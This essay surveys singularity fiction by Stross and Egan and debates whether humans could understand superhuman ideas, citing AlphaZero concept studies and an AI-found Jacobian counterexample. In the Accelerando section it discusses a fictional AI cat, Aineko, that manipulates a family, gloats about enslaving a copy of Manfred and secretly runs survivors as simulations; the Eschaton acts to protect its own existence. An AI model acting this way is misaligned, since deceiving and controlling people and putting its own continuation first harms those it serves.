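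In the last story, Aineko turns up at Sirhan's house after a long absence and asks for Manfred. A copy of Manfred who went exploring has sent a message offering a short cut to the great minds at the edge of the observable universe. Aineko suspects a trap. It wants to run a fresh copy of Manfred in a sealed simulation, show him the message, and then destroy the simulation, letting out only a yes-or-no answer.

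Stross explains this plan completely. Aineko can't spare the copy for answering yes, because the copy would then have a reason to lie. Aineko also can't let out more than one bit of information, because a hostile message could hide an attack in anything longer. Readers can check that this reasoning is sound, but it is ordinary computer security that a competent human engineer could have come up with.

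Stross names other things without depicting them. Aineko says that its model of human consciousness is complete, and hints that it uses a "Turing Oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary computer can settle. Stross doesn't show what either would be like to use. When Sirhan asks what the message promises, Aineko answers, "Everything." Aineko also says that only a conscious being can vouch for such a message, but doesn't explain why.

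The family sees the rest from outside. Sirhan senses the cat Aineko, which is rubbing against his leg, as something like a black hole in the local network. Manfred stops looking for objections because he assumes the cat has already thought of them. Aineko then tells Manfred and Pamela that it broke up their marriage because Manfred was idle when he was content. When Manfred agrees to the copying, Aineko gloats that he has given it permission to enslave him. Little Manni, who has a blade for a third arm, then kills the cat's body.

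Afterwards Manfred decides that Aineko meant all this to happen. He thinks it wanted to leave the family for good, and gave them reasons to hate it so that they would feel the matter was closed. If he is right, this is Vingean uncertainty in retrospect, since nobody could predict the cat's moves but it got what it wanted. The only evidence, though, is Manfred's opinion and a ghostly laugh, and a failed plan would have left the same body on the floor. A human could also easily use the same trick of insulting people until they throw you out.

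### Refugees, or pets?

Stross later gave a darker reading in a comment on the LessWrong post, made no later than early 2026. He wrote that Aineko narrates the book, is not benevolent, and took the form of a pet because people are easier to manipulate that way. He also wrote that the survivors in the last chapter are simulations Aineko is running for its own reasons, and that most of humanity is dead by chapter eight. The post's author, who had called the story reasonably nice, replied that this had not come across.

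The text gives some support to the claim that Aineko, the cat, is the narrator. The narrator opens the last chapter by wondering whom "we'll" find there and goes on to call human settlement an "infestation" of "canned apes", which sounds very much like Aineko. If Aineko is the narrator, the only evidence for its brilliant exit is its own story. The claim about simulations has less support. Pamela seems to come from the cat's memory of her, and Manfred walks through a place that Stross calls the physical world "or a reasonable simulation thereof". A careful reader could suspect the truth but not prove it.

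Critics have mostly judged the book by its surface story, in which the survivors are real refugees. The SF Encyclopedia's *Stross, Charles* describes it as science fiction's fullest attempt yet to depict the impact of a singularity on human life. The encyclopedia's entry on the singularity notes that the book's characters witness the event from outside and remain essentially human, however often they upload or return from the dead. Both judgments are fair, because Stross depicts the impact in great detail but hardly depicts what causes it.

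Fourmilab's *Accelerando* finds the novel's scenario essentially Ray Kurzweil's, and The Stone City's *Accelerando* (2005) traces the early chapters to Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Stross told AFP that he drew instead on the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts discussed self-improving AI and space colonies, and that Kurzweil had "strip-mined" the same conversations.

Maria (2009), in *Why you should read Charles Stross*, found the copying of characters in the later chapters less satisfying emotionally, though she thought it brought out questions about identity. She compared these chapters to the second half of *Wuthering Heights*, in which pale copies of the original cast act out the same drama. Her complaint is relevant to the claim that readers would not care about posthuman lives, because her interest weakened as the characters moved away from their originals, even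 though they had not moved very far.

The refugees' home is still a kind of post-singularity world. Rooms in one house are light-years apart, and children kill one another at play because the city can restore them. Manfred, recently resurrected, is dazzled by it but also thinks of it as a "shanty town", whose people can no more compete with the Offspring than an early hominid could have worked as a rocket scientist. Stross shows what it might be like to be rich, safe and permanently unimportant. He goes further than Vinge did in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, because no change in the laws of physics protects these people.

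### The Eschaton

*Singularity Sky* (2003) is a more cautious book. Stross wrote it first, in 1995 and 1996, according to Boing Boing's *Charlie Stross's autobiography* (2009). Its singularity happened long before the story begins, when an AI called the Eschaton emerged and scattered most of the people on Earth across planets around other stars. It left them one important rule, that nobody may use time travel to interfere with its past.

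In the plot, a stuffy interstellar empire modeled on tsarist Russia sends a fleet along a forbidden route through time. The Eschaton works against the fleet through a human agent, an engineer named Martin Springfield. Readers can understand its motive, which is to protect its own existence, but they see almost nothing else of its mind. Giving it a single intelligible motive lets Stross keep a near-god at the edge of a comic war story. It also leaves him much less to say about how the singularity changed anyone, since the empire has done its best to live as if the singularity had never happened.

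### Stross's own opinion

Many readers read *Accelerando* as a prophecy. In *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011), Stross complained about letters from people who assumed he was a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". His short answer to them was that Santa Claus doesn't exist. *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity?* (2011) sets out his three arguments, which concern human-level AI, mind uploading and the idea that we live in a simulation.

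Stross expected no AI takeoff, fast or slow. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quotes his forecast of "increasingly solicitous machines" that sense people's needs and respond to them. Such a machine would treat its user's needs as its own. In a passage that CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity* reproduces, he wrote that it would be no more likely to raise its own intelligence than a person's right hand is to grow a motorcycle and ride away.

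The comparison doesn't settle much, because a machine with no wishes of its own might still design a smarter machine if that was the best way to solve its user's problem. Stross was more open to the idea of uploading, which he thought was not obviously impossible, though he expected it to cause enormous theological disputes. Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity* also quotes him conceding that he could not prove there would be no singularity.

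His doubts began as complaints that other writers had misused Vinge's idea as "magic pixie dust that could do anything", as he put it in an interview quoted by Canavan (2008). More recently he has treated belief in the singularity as a religion, telling AFP that relatively bright former Christians with an interest in technology had reinvented one. In his LessWrong comment he also dismissed current AI as a hype bubble that would burst within months. The bubble had not burst by December 2026, and by then AI had proved several famous mathematical conjectures.

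### When events overtake the author

Stross has also said for years that the near future has become very hard to write about, a complaint similar to Vinge's but with a different cause. io9's *Charles Stross Says You Can No Longer Write Near-Future Science Fiction* reported his argument that publishing is so slow that the world has moved past a novel by the time it appears. Futurismic's *The near future is not amenable to fiction writers* describes how real events twice wrecked a book he was working on. The second time, a British general election produced a coalition between the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats, which he had not foreseen.

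Politics made the near future even harder for Stross to write about. In his talk "Dude, you broke the future", Stross (2018) called the near future "ridiculously hard to predict". In an essay on science fiction after the votes of 2016, he wrote that global politics had gone "nonlinear" that year. In 2025 he told AFP that he was "fleeing screaming" from near-future settings.

Stross's difficulty is with forecasting ordinary human events, and no superhuman mind was involved in this one. Everyone in Britain could understand the coalition the day after it formed, and Stross could have written about it if he had known it was coming. A novel published the day he finished it would largely avoid the problem. Stross pointed out that a far-future setting also insulates a writer from current events, since a story set in 2400 does not depend on who won in 2016. For Vinge, however, setting a story further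 ahead only moves it deeper into the world that nobody can extrapolate.

Stross doesn't regard prediction as his job. In the Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Charles Stross* (2025), he said that science fiction writers are entertainers who sometimes predict correctly by accident. He gave two of his own police novels as examples. In *Halting State*, spies coordinate through online games, which he believed had since happened. In *Rule 34*, AI without consciousness plays an alarming part in human relationships, which he called a near miss at predicting the present.

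Stross is now writing space opera. He told AFP that in one of his projects, humanity's distant descendants fight holy wars over who will set the rules in a digital heaven that nobody has built yet. The setting is so remote that an election can't make the story outdated, and he has no superhuman minds to depict because the singularity never arrives.

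## Are there ideas that no human could ever understand?

In *Accelerando*, Stross compares humans trying to imagine the Vile Offspring's thoughts to a nematode worm confronted with a microprocessor. Vinge made similar comparisons with a dog, a goldfish and a flatworm. These comparisons depend on the assumption that no human could understand some ideas, however patiently someone explained them. So does the concept of strong superhumanity, meaning a mind better in kind than a human one. If people could eventually understand anything, a superhuman mind would differ from theirs only in speed and memory, and an author could treat it as weakly superhuman.

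Greg Egan, an Australian science fiction writer with a degree in mathematics, thinks that the assumption is probably false.

### Egan's notebook

Egan explained why in a 2009 interview with Russell Blackford for the magazine *Aurealis*. Blackford asked him about Freud's remark that science keeps wounding human pride, first by moving the Earth from the center of the universe and then by showing that people are animals. Egan thought this process has a limit. In his view, humans have crossed a threshold that puts them "on an equal footing" with any other being that can reason abstractly.

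He based this on a fact about computers. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. Turing showed that a single machine can imitate any other if the other machine's rules are first written on its tape. Computer scientists call a machine with this ability Turing complete. Almost every ordinary computer would qualify if it had unlimited memory. Egan said that if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time.

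He suspects that something "broadly similar" is true of minds. Other beings might think faster or know more facts, but they would use the same basic general-purpose tools. Humans could come to understand anything that aliens with a billion-year-old culture had to say, given enough patience and "a very large notebook".

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had made much the same argument a year earlier in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He was willing to believe in a singularity eventually, but not in machines as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. He compared expecting such machines to expecting a computer as far beyond Turing's machine as Turing's machine is beyond a finite automaton.

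A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no tape. It cannot check whether the brackets match in formulas of every length, because it loses count when too many are open. With a tape and suitable rules, it can keep count and do everything else that any known computer can do. No later improvement expands the classes of problems a computer can solve, and a faster machine only solves the same ones sooner.

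Aaronson concluded that people could still understand history after a singularity, but only by playing it in "extreme slow motion". He guessed that human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away. That timeline looks far too long in 2026, but his argument about understanding does not depend on it.

Understanding a civilization of faster minds may be easier than replaying its history in slow motion. If those minds ran ten thousand times faster than ours, one year of their history would take us ten thousand years to replay, but we might need only a summary. Historians of the Roman Empire leave out nearly everything, and a reader can still learn a good deal about five centuries in a weekend. Whether the same would work for a superhuman civilization depends on whether its history can be summarized in a way people could follow.

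### Deutsch's universal explainers

The British physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, reached a similar conclusion in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that anyone can explain.

Deutsch points out that systems people build for a narrow purpose sometimes turn out to have no limit. Tally marks become impractical for large numbers, but ten digits and a rule about their positions can express any whole number. An alphabet can spell words that nobody has coined yet. Deutsch thinks human thought made a similar jump when people became able to create explanations. In his view, no other creature could reach a higher level of explanation, just as no numeral system can express more whole numbers than ours.

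He considers the possibility that other minds could understand things we can't. If we lack only speed or memory, we can use computers to add both. He argues that claiming any other limit amounts to claiming that the world can't be explained, which he regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

This last step seems too quick. An explanation could be natural and still have too many interlocking parts for a human brain to consider at once. Deutsch would presumably call that a shortage of memory, which people could fix by adding more. But using a computer is not the same as having a larger working memory, and someone who enlarged their brain would no longer be the ordinary reader Vinge was worried about.

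Deutsch's theory also implies that even a very unintelligent person could make new discoveries in quantum physics, given enough time and interest in the subject. Many people will find this hard to accept. In DYEL's *Ted Chiang's Understand*, a podcast episode about Chiang's story, the hosts introduce the theory and ask whether "the dumbest guy you know" could really make such discoveries.

### Following the rules

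The most serious objection to Egan is that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. The philosopher John Searle published the best-known illustration in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside push questions in Chinese through a slot. The man looks up the shapes in his book, copies out the shapes it prescribes, and pushes his copy back through the slot. The rules are so good that the people outside believe they are writing to a native speaker, but the man has no idea what any of it means.

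Searle wanted to show that running a program is never enough for understanding. Many philosophers answer that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, book and notes does understand Chinese. This dispute hardly affects Egan's argument, because both sides agree that the man himself doesn't understand Chinese. A person who worked through a superhuman mind's program in a very large notebook would be in the same position. The finished notebook might contain a wonderful idea without the person knowing what it was.

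The argument from Turing completeness also proves too much, because a machine needs very few rules to be Turing complete. The mathematician Yurii Rogozhin found a universal machine with only 22. A trainer might conceivably teach 22 rules to a dog. With unlimited time and paper, that dog could run any program, including one that solves calculus problems or imitates its owner's brain. Nobody would say that the dog understood calculus. So if Turing completeness were enough for understanding, both Vinge's dog and its owner would be the equal of any superhuman mind.

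In Egan's defense, he said only that something similar to Turing completeness applies to minds. He seems to rely on people's ability to invent a symbol for a new idea and then reason with the symbol. He told Blackford that scientists thinking about "advanced" concepts are mostly doing fairly simple things to unfamiliar ideas, and that plenty of card games have more complicated rules than tensor calculus, the mathematics of general relativity.

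Students of tensor calculus often begin like the man in Searle's room, manipulating symbols by following the rules in a textbook. After a few months, many of them understand what the symbols are for and can handle problems the textbook didn't cover. The man in the room never reaches that stage, because his rulebook connects the shapes only to other shapes. Egan assumes that a patient human could get from the first stage to the second with any idea, which may be true, but Turing did not prove it.

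### One hour, a million times faster

A human might be able to understand an idea in principle but need more than a lifetime to think it through. Suppose a mind works exactly like a human one but a million times faster, and spends an hour on a problem. A person would need a million hours to think the same thoughts, which is 114 years without sleep, or 342 years at eight hours a day. Generations of scholars could share the work, but none of them would have thought it all through.

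Following another mind's thoughts is easier when a human brain could have had each of them. If the other mind is built differently, the person may have to simulate it step by step. In principle, anyone could reproduce Einstein's thinking this way, but it would take far too long. Kurzweil's lower estimate for a human brain was 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. Someone who did one calculation per second by hand would need about 317 million years to simulate a single second of an ordinary person's thinking. The estimate is rough, but it shows that even a very large notebook would be little help in practice.

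Even unlimited time might not be enough. A notebook can in theory be as long as Turing's unlimited tape, but people can combine ideas only when they have them in mind, and they forget. A student who learns 10 facts a day and forgets 1 percent of what she knows each day would stop making progress at 1,000 facts, because she would then forget as many as she learns. If a subject makes sense only to someone who knows 1,500 facts at once, she would never understand it, even if she lived forever. A classmate who learns 20 facts a day and forgets at the same rate would know 1,500 in about 138 days.

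Real learning is much less tidy, but the example shows how a modest difference in speed can produce an absolute difference in what two people can understand, even if they have the same kind of mind. This may partly explain why some people never master ideas that others find easy. Deutsch could say that they lacked interest, time or a decent teacher, and in many cases he would be right, but this is harder to say of someone with a severe intellectual disability. If Egan's threshold exists, it depends on ability rather than species, and some humans are probably below it.

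People can get around small memories by packing many ideas into one. A student who understands what a prime number is no longer needs to remember the definition as a list of conditions, and can use "prime" as a single piece in a larger thought. This would solve the slower student's problem if her 1,500 facts could be packed into 200. The disagreement with Egan then depends on whether people can pack every important truth small enough, which is a question about the world as well as about brains.

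### The chimpanzee and the Rubik's Cube

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that human brains will sometimes fail to understand an idea. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), he mainly asked whether people who lived forever would run out of interesting things to do, as one of Egan's characters seems to when he carves hundreds of thousands of table legs. He noted in passing that Egan apparently believed humans can understand anything understandable, and Egan soon confirmed in an interview that he held this view.

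Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Someone who solves one for the first time, without help, may discover the idea of an operator, a sequence of turns that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. The solver may also discover parity, which explains why turning can never produce certain arrangements. Yudkowsky met these ideas as a child, when he struggled for months with a cube that somebody had reassembled in an unsolvable position. He was willing to bet that nobody could train a chimpanzee to solve the cube, let alone understand parity.

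He then wrote that some insights require "a brain of sufficient size and sufficient design", and that humans are not the maximum. He qualified this with "as best I can grasp" and declined to elaborate. The post states the opposing view clearly but gives little support for it beyond the chimpanzee example.

Yudkowsky gives a mathematical argument for a related claim, that deep insights never run out. The Busy Beaver number for a given number of states is the longest running time among Turing machines with that many states that eventually stop when started on a blank tape. For one to four states, the numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. For five, Yudkowsky gave 47,176,870 as the suspected answer, and an online collaboration proved it in 2024. No single method can find all the numbers, because it would also reveal whether any given program ever stops, and Turing proved that no general method can do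 that. Larger machines therefore keep behaving in ways that nobody could have derived from the smaller ones.

This supports Egan about as much as it supports Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky says that a person with infinite time would eventually notice each record-breaking machine. The ideas never run out, but the argument does not identify any that another mind could understand and a human could not. If a superhuman mind is a kind of computer, it has no general method for finding the numbers either.

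The two sides still disagree about how many thresholds there are. Egan and Deutsch believe there is only one, with dogs and chimpanzees below it and humans above. Yudkowsky expects more thresholds above humans. Vinge's main support for strong superhumanity was his fast-thinking dog, but it gives no reason to prefer either view, because both sides would expect the dog to gain no human insight in its thousand years.

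Humans were the first animals on Earth to build a civilization, and it would be surprising luck if the minimum intelligence needed for that were also enough to understand everything. A defender of Deutsch can answer that it isn't luck, because the ability to explain things is what made civilization possible. This is a reasonable reply, but it isn't independent evidence that the ability has no limits, since people might have built cities with a very good but limited ability to explain things.

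### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Chess provides some evidence, because programs have played it better than any human for decades. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between its neural network and human chess concepts. This fits Egan's suspicion that different minds use the same basic tools, though one might expect the same of any two good players of the same game.

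Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players did not have. AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing the sequences of moves that might follow. The researchers recorded the activity in its network along the sequence it chose and along those it rejected. They then searched for simple patterns that consistently separated the two, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

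To find the teachable concepts, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each candidate concept and checked whether it improved on examples it had not seen. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They also removed concepts that they could reconstruct as well from human games as from AlphaZero's own.

The researchers then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all from the top 0.004 percent of the world's ranked players. Each player was given three or four concepts and tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each. The players then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles before trying new ones on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained a concept, so the players had to work out from examples what the positions had in common.

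All four improved after the lesson. Out of 12 problems, one went from 0 correct to 5, another from 4 to 7, and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3, and worse on 2.

In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further forward, where a black pawn could immediately chase it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, though White seems to have wasted a move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained what was good about it.

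This is evidence that a human can learn an idea from a superhuman player and apply it to a new case, which the man in Searle's room could not do. But the study is small, and without a comparison group of untaught players, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the concepts. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and admit that the lesson may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. The players also did not always trust the ideas they had learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that they often wrote down AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

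That version describes AlphaZero's knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment can support this only for the concepts shown to the grandmasters. Many of the rejected candidates were probably noise or useless outside a single position. But because the researchers deliberately kept the teachable ones, the result doesn't provide an estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught.

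### The Jacobian counterexample

A more striking case came from mathematics in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a rule stretches space near each point. If it has the same nonzero value everywhere, the rule is reversible locally, meaning that two different inputs never give the same output if they are close enough together. The conjecture was that any such rule must be reversible everywhere, however far apart the inputs are.

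Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used the company's Claude Fable 5 to find a rule for which this is false, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. He announced it in what Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* calls a very casual social media post. The rule takes three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and produces these three:

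- (1 + *xy*)<sup>3</sup>*z* + *y*<sup>2</sup>(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)<sup>2</sup>*z* + 3*xy*<sup>2</sup>(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*<sup>2</sup>*y* − *x*<sup>3</sup>*z*

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so if the conjecture were true, different inputs would always give different outputs. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check part of this with school algebra. The last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 for the second input and −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 for the third.

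Others confirmed the result almost immediately. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The mathematical physicist John Baez wrote that "a bunch of us" had already verified it by computer, and Baez (2026) linked to a post on the subject by Greg Egan.

The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification", but he didn't think that checking the answer explained it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) pointed out that the determinant of such a rule could have had about 1,300 terms besides the constant. All of them have to vanish, and the rule's three formulas have only 360 coefficients in total that can be adjusted to achieve this. Presented as bare formulas, the example looks like a "massive miracle".

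Within two days mathematicians had explained most of what seemed miraculous about the counterexample. Tao's version of the explanation starts with multiplying polynomials. Multiplying a linear expression, such as *t* − 1, by a quadratic one, such as (*t* − 2)(*t* − 3), gives a cubic. The cubic alone doesn't show which pair produced it, because the linear expression could also have been *t* − 2 or *t* − 3. So three different inputs give the same output. But if the linear expression was *t* − 1 and both expressions change very slightly, the linear one's root will still be close to 1, which makes it easy to recover the pair. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires.

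The pairs of expressions form a space with too many dimensions, so Tao shows how to cut it down to three and relabel the points with three ordinary coordinates. He could verify by calculation that one way of cutting it down works, but he wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

This example shows that finding an idea, checking it and understanding it are three different abilities, which the comparison with a dog does not distinguish. For decades no mathematician could find the counterexample. Once they had it, they could check it in minutes, and within two days they understood most of why it works. Experts may therefore find it quite easy to follow an idea that they could not have produced. Campbell's point that nobody can write a superhuman character's thoughts gives little reason to think that nobody could understand them.

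### Proofs that nobody absorbs

Some results are hard to treat this way. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about whether whole numbers can be colored red or blue so that no triple like 3, 4 and 5 is all one color. In these triples, the squares of the first two numbers add up to the square of the third. Such a coloring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. Their computer proof takes up about 200 terabytes. A person reading a thousand characters a minute without stopping would need around 380,000 years to finish it.

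People understand the question, the answer and the method, which was to divide the problem into an enormous number of cases and eliminate them, but they have no explanation for why the limit falls at 7,825. There may be a short explanation that nobody has found, or there may be none beyond the cases themselves. If there is none, a mind with a vast memory would know the proof better than we do without having any insight we lack.

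AI could produce many more proofs that people accept without understanding. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* (2026) suggests that even the world's best mathematicians may struggle to understand them. In *Even more on AI and math* (2026), a researcher whose own open problem an AI had solved expects that humans won't understand many future proofs, if only because they won't have time to go through them all. The researcher could follow this proof only after years of work on related results, and wondered whether anyone would put in those years if an AI could provide the answer within an hour at the press of a button. If not, people could stop understanding new mathematics long before they reached any limit of the human brain.

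These examples are weak evidence about minds far stronger than today's AI. AlphaZero plays a game that people invented, and the Jacobian counterexample answers a question that people asked, in notation they already used. The examples are also skewed by selection, because people count a machine's idea as a success for human understanding once they understand it. An idea permanently beyond them would probably look like noise, or like a device that worked for no apparent reason, so nobody could cite it as an example.

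A stronger version of the AlphaZero experiment might detect such ideas indirectly. Researchers could take concepts that one machine reliably learns from another and try to teach them to people, with many more learners and much more time. If some concepts consistently improved the machines' performance but never any human's, that would count against Egan, though he could still reply that people needed more time. The grandmasters' worse results on two concepts are not such evidence, because four puzzles before and four after are too few to distinguish a barrier to understanding from chance variation.

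On present evidence, Vinge's animal comparisons are exaggerated, because people can follow at least some ideas that they could not find. For a novelist, though, the length of an explanation matters more than whether people could eventually understand it. A reader may give a novel ten hours, while Egan's patient human with the notebook has unlimited time. The trick with the cubic takes a paragraph to explain, so a superhuman character could explain it in conversation. If the character's best ideas were more like the 200-terabyte proof, the author could only report that they existed, even if every reader could have understood them eventually.

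## How does Greg Egan write about posthuman lives from the inside?

If Egan is right that a patient human could understand any mind, an author can show posthumans directly. His novel *Diaspora* (1997) puts them in nearly every scene. It begins in 2975, when people have lived as software for nine centuries, so its characters don't have to adjust to the change as the family in *Accelerando* does. Egan told Marisa O'Keeffe in 1998 that he wanted readers to see this world as an insider would, as "perfectly normal". In his earlier *Permutation City* (1994), people are only starting to copy their minds into computers, and they find it traumatic. In *Diaspora* he wanted life as software to seem ordinary and life in a body strange and limiting.

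Most of humanity's descendants are "citizens", conscious programs that live in computer communities called polises. "Gleisners" are conscious programs in robot bodies. "Fleshers" still have biological bodies, though many have altered their genes.

### Growing a citizen

*Orphanogenesis*, the opening chapter of Egan's novel (1997), describes the creation of a citizen who has no parents. Most children of Konishi polis have at least one parent, but the conceptory, an unconscious program that creates children, occasionally makes an orphan to test untried variations.

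In Egan's *Diaspora*, a mind starts as a mind seed, a string of a billion instruction codes. Each code is six bits long, so it has 64 possible values, the same number as DNA's three-letter words. The founders of the polis translated the first seeds from DNA. Some codes have to stay fixed or no mind will form. Others control known traits, and nobody has yet tried changing the rest. For an orphan, the conceptory picks a thousand of these untried codes and sets them at random. Usually the only reliable way to predict the result would be to carry out every computation that the altered seed would carry out, much as someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. But here, doing the computation would create the mind.

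Copies of the seed spread through a block of computer memory. The copies are identical, but each responds to the pattern of data around it, so they build different parts of the mind, much as identical cells in a flower bud become petals or stamens. Meaningless pulses then run through the half-built networks, and the software keeps the connections where enough pulses arrive together.

The orphan begins to fetch material from the polis library, starting with a picture of a lion and the word for it. At first it has only detectors that each recognize one picture or one word. These link up, so that the picture primes the detector for the word before the word arrives, and the orphan begins to expect things. The links grow into symbols that can trigger one another when no lion is in view. The symbols compete for an output channel that loops back to the input, and the orphan hears its first thought,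 "Lion chasing antelope." At this point it is less than a quarter of an hour old in Earth time and does not know that it exists.

Readers learn the ideas in the order the orphan acquires the abilities. For example, Egan shows the orphan's drives toward novelty and pattern at work in the library long before he uses the word "infotrope" for the structure that searches for missing explanations. Literary Hub's *In Praise of the Info Dump* defends the long technical explanations that science fiction critics often complain about. This chapter is a good argument for them, because Egan uses almost every explanation within a page or two.

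The orphan gets bored with a library that never answers and finds a public square, where it pesters three citizens named Inoshiro, Gabriel and Blanca. It also notices a fourth citizen, which is its own image, visible only when its point of view drifts away from where the image appears. The orphan takes this citizen for a separate person who is unusually easy to predict, and calls that person Yatima, which is Swahili for "orphan".

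The orphan gives its symbol for each of the others a small model of a mind, so that it can predict what they will do. In its first model of Inoshiro, Inoshiro wants whatever the orphan wants. The model keeps failing until it is no longer tied to the orphan's own wants and starts to fit what Inoshiro does.

Blanca then takes the orphan to watch gleisners deflect an asteroid. The orphan sees that the rock is moving in a straight line and flies along with it to let the crowd know. A laser fires, the rock shifts slightly, and the orphan realizes it was wrong about what everyone knew and wanted. When Gabriel asks why Inoshiro thinks Yatima did this, the orphan says it doesn't know what Inoshiro thinks. Yatima is the only citizen whose thoughts it knows with certainty, so it no longer needs a separate model of Yatima's mind. The network replaces the model with connections to the mind itself. The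 thought "I think that Yatima thinks that I think" loops for a moment, then settles, and Yatima says, "I know what I'm thinking."

The grammar changes at the same moment. Until then, the narrator calls the orphan "it" and writes about Yatima as somebody else. From that line on, the narrator calls the orphan "Yatima" and "ve", the pronoun citizens use for one another.

I don't know a better account in fiction of a mind coming into being than the opening chapter of Egan's *Diaspora*. But Yatima, like Vinge's chimpanzee, starts below the reader's level and only rises roughly to it by the chapter's end, which is easier to write than a mind that goes beyond it. Campbell's claim that nobody could write the story was about that harder case.

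### Life in the polis

Citizens choose what they perceive. In the square, a fountain sprays droplets of liquid silver that turn into winged piglets and fly around before diving back in. At the asteroid, Yatima sees the stars at almost every frequency from radio waves to gamma rays. Citizens also send out tags, which work a little like smells and prove who they are.

Most citizens have no gender, so Egan uses "ve", "vis" and "ver". The reviewer for The New Atlantis was surprised at how quickly these became familiar. Egan told O'Keeffe that when a character in his 1995 novel *Distress* fell in love with an asexual person, one reviewer found the idea laughable and could not conceive of such a love. The two reactions suggest that readers who find something "inconceivable" may only need a few chapters to get used to it.

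Citizens can edit their own values too. An "outlook" is a program that monitors a citizen's mind and adjusts it to maintain a chosen set of tastes or beliefs. When Yatima tries one, art that had meant nothing becomes moving. The danger is that an outlook can make a citizen want to keep it. Dynamic Subspace's *Artificial Self-Creation in the Science Fiction of Greg Egan* (2014) finds that Egan leaves readers to consider whether such permanent changes are reckless or inspired.

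However, nobody can edit another citizen. Once Yatima is self-aware, the polis gives ver sole control of the software around vis mind, and Egan makes this a law that the system cannot break. So a citizen who goes mad may suffer for ages without anyone being able to help. Vinge suspected that superhuman minds would merge and share pieces of themselves until separate characters disappeared. Egan's citizens could presumably do the same, but this law keeps them apart, which lets him write a novel with distinct characters.

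Egan's posthumans, freed from disease and poverty, spend their time on friendship, art, physics and mathematics. Yatima explores the Truth Mines, a virtual landscape of theorems, and learns one which implies that every closed surface without holes has the same total curvature, however it bends. A cube roughly illustrates this. Three right angles meet at each corner and add up to 270 degrees, 90 short of the 360 around a point on a flat surface, so the eight corners have a total shortfall of 720. On a pyramid made of four equilateral triangles, three angles of 60 degrees meet at each corner, which is 180 short, and the four corners again total 720. Yatima finds such results thrilling, and a reader who enjoys this one briefly shares a posthuman's pleasure.

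Two neutron stars then collide millions of years earlier than expected, and the radiation devastates the Earth and kills most of the fleshers. The survivors send a thousand copies of a polis to the stars to find out why the collision happened and how to escape the next disaster.

### Out of one another's reach

In *Diaspora*, the fleshers' engineered mutations have created communication problems throughout the species, according to Publishers Weekly. One group, the dream apes, descends from people who gave up language. In Atlanta, fleshers called bridgers respond by altering themselves in small steps, so that each can understand the neighbors on either side. A message can then pass along the chain between people who could never talk directly.

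Orlando, a bridger who becomes a citizen, uses the method again in a universe with five dimensions of space. He makes a series of altered copies of himself, each a little closer to the minds of the aliens who live there, until the last can talk to them. Egan replaces Vinge's wall with a distance that people can cross in stages. This requires a workable mind at every stage. If Yudkowsky is right about further thresholds above humans, the chain could break at one of them. Egan also still writes what the aliens tell Orlando's last copy in plain English.

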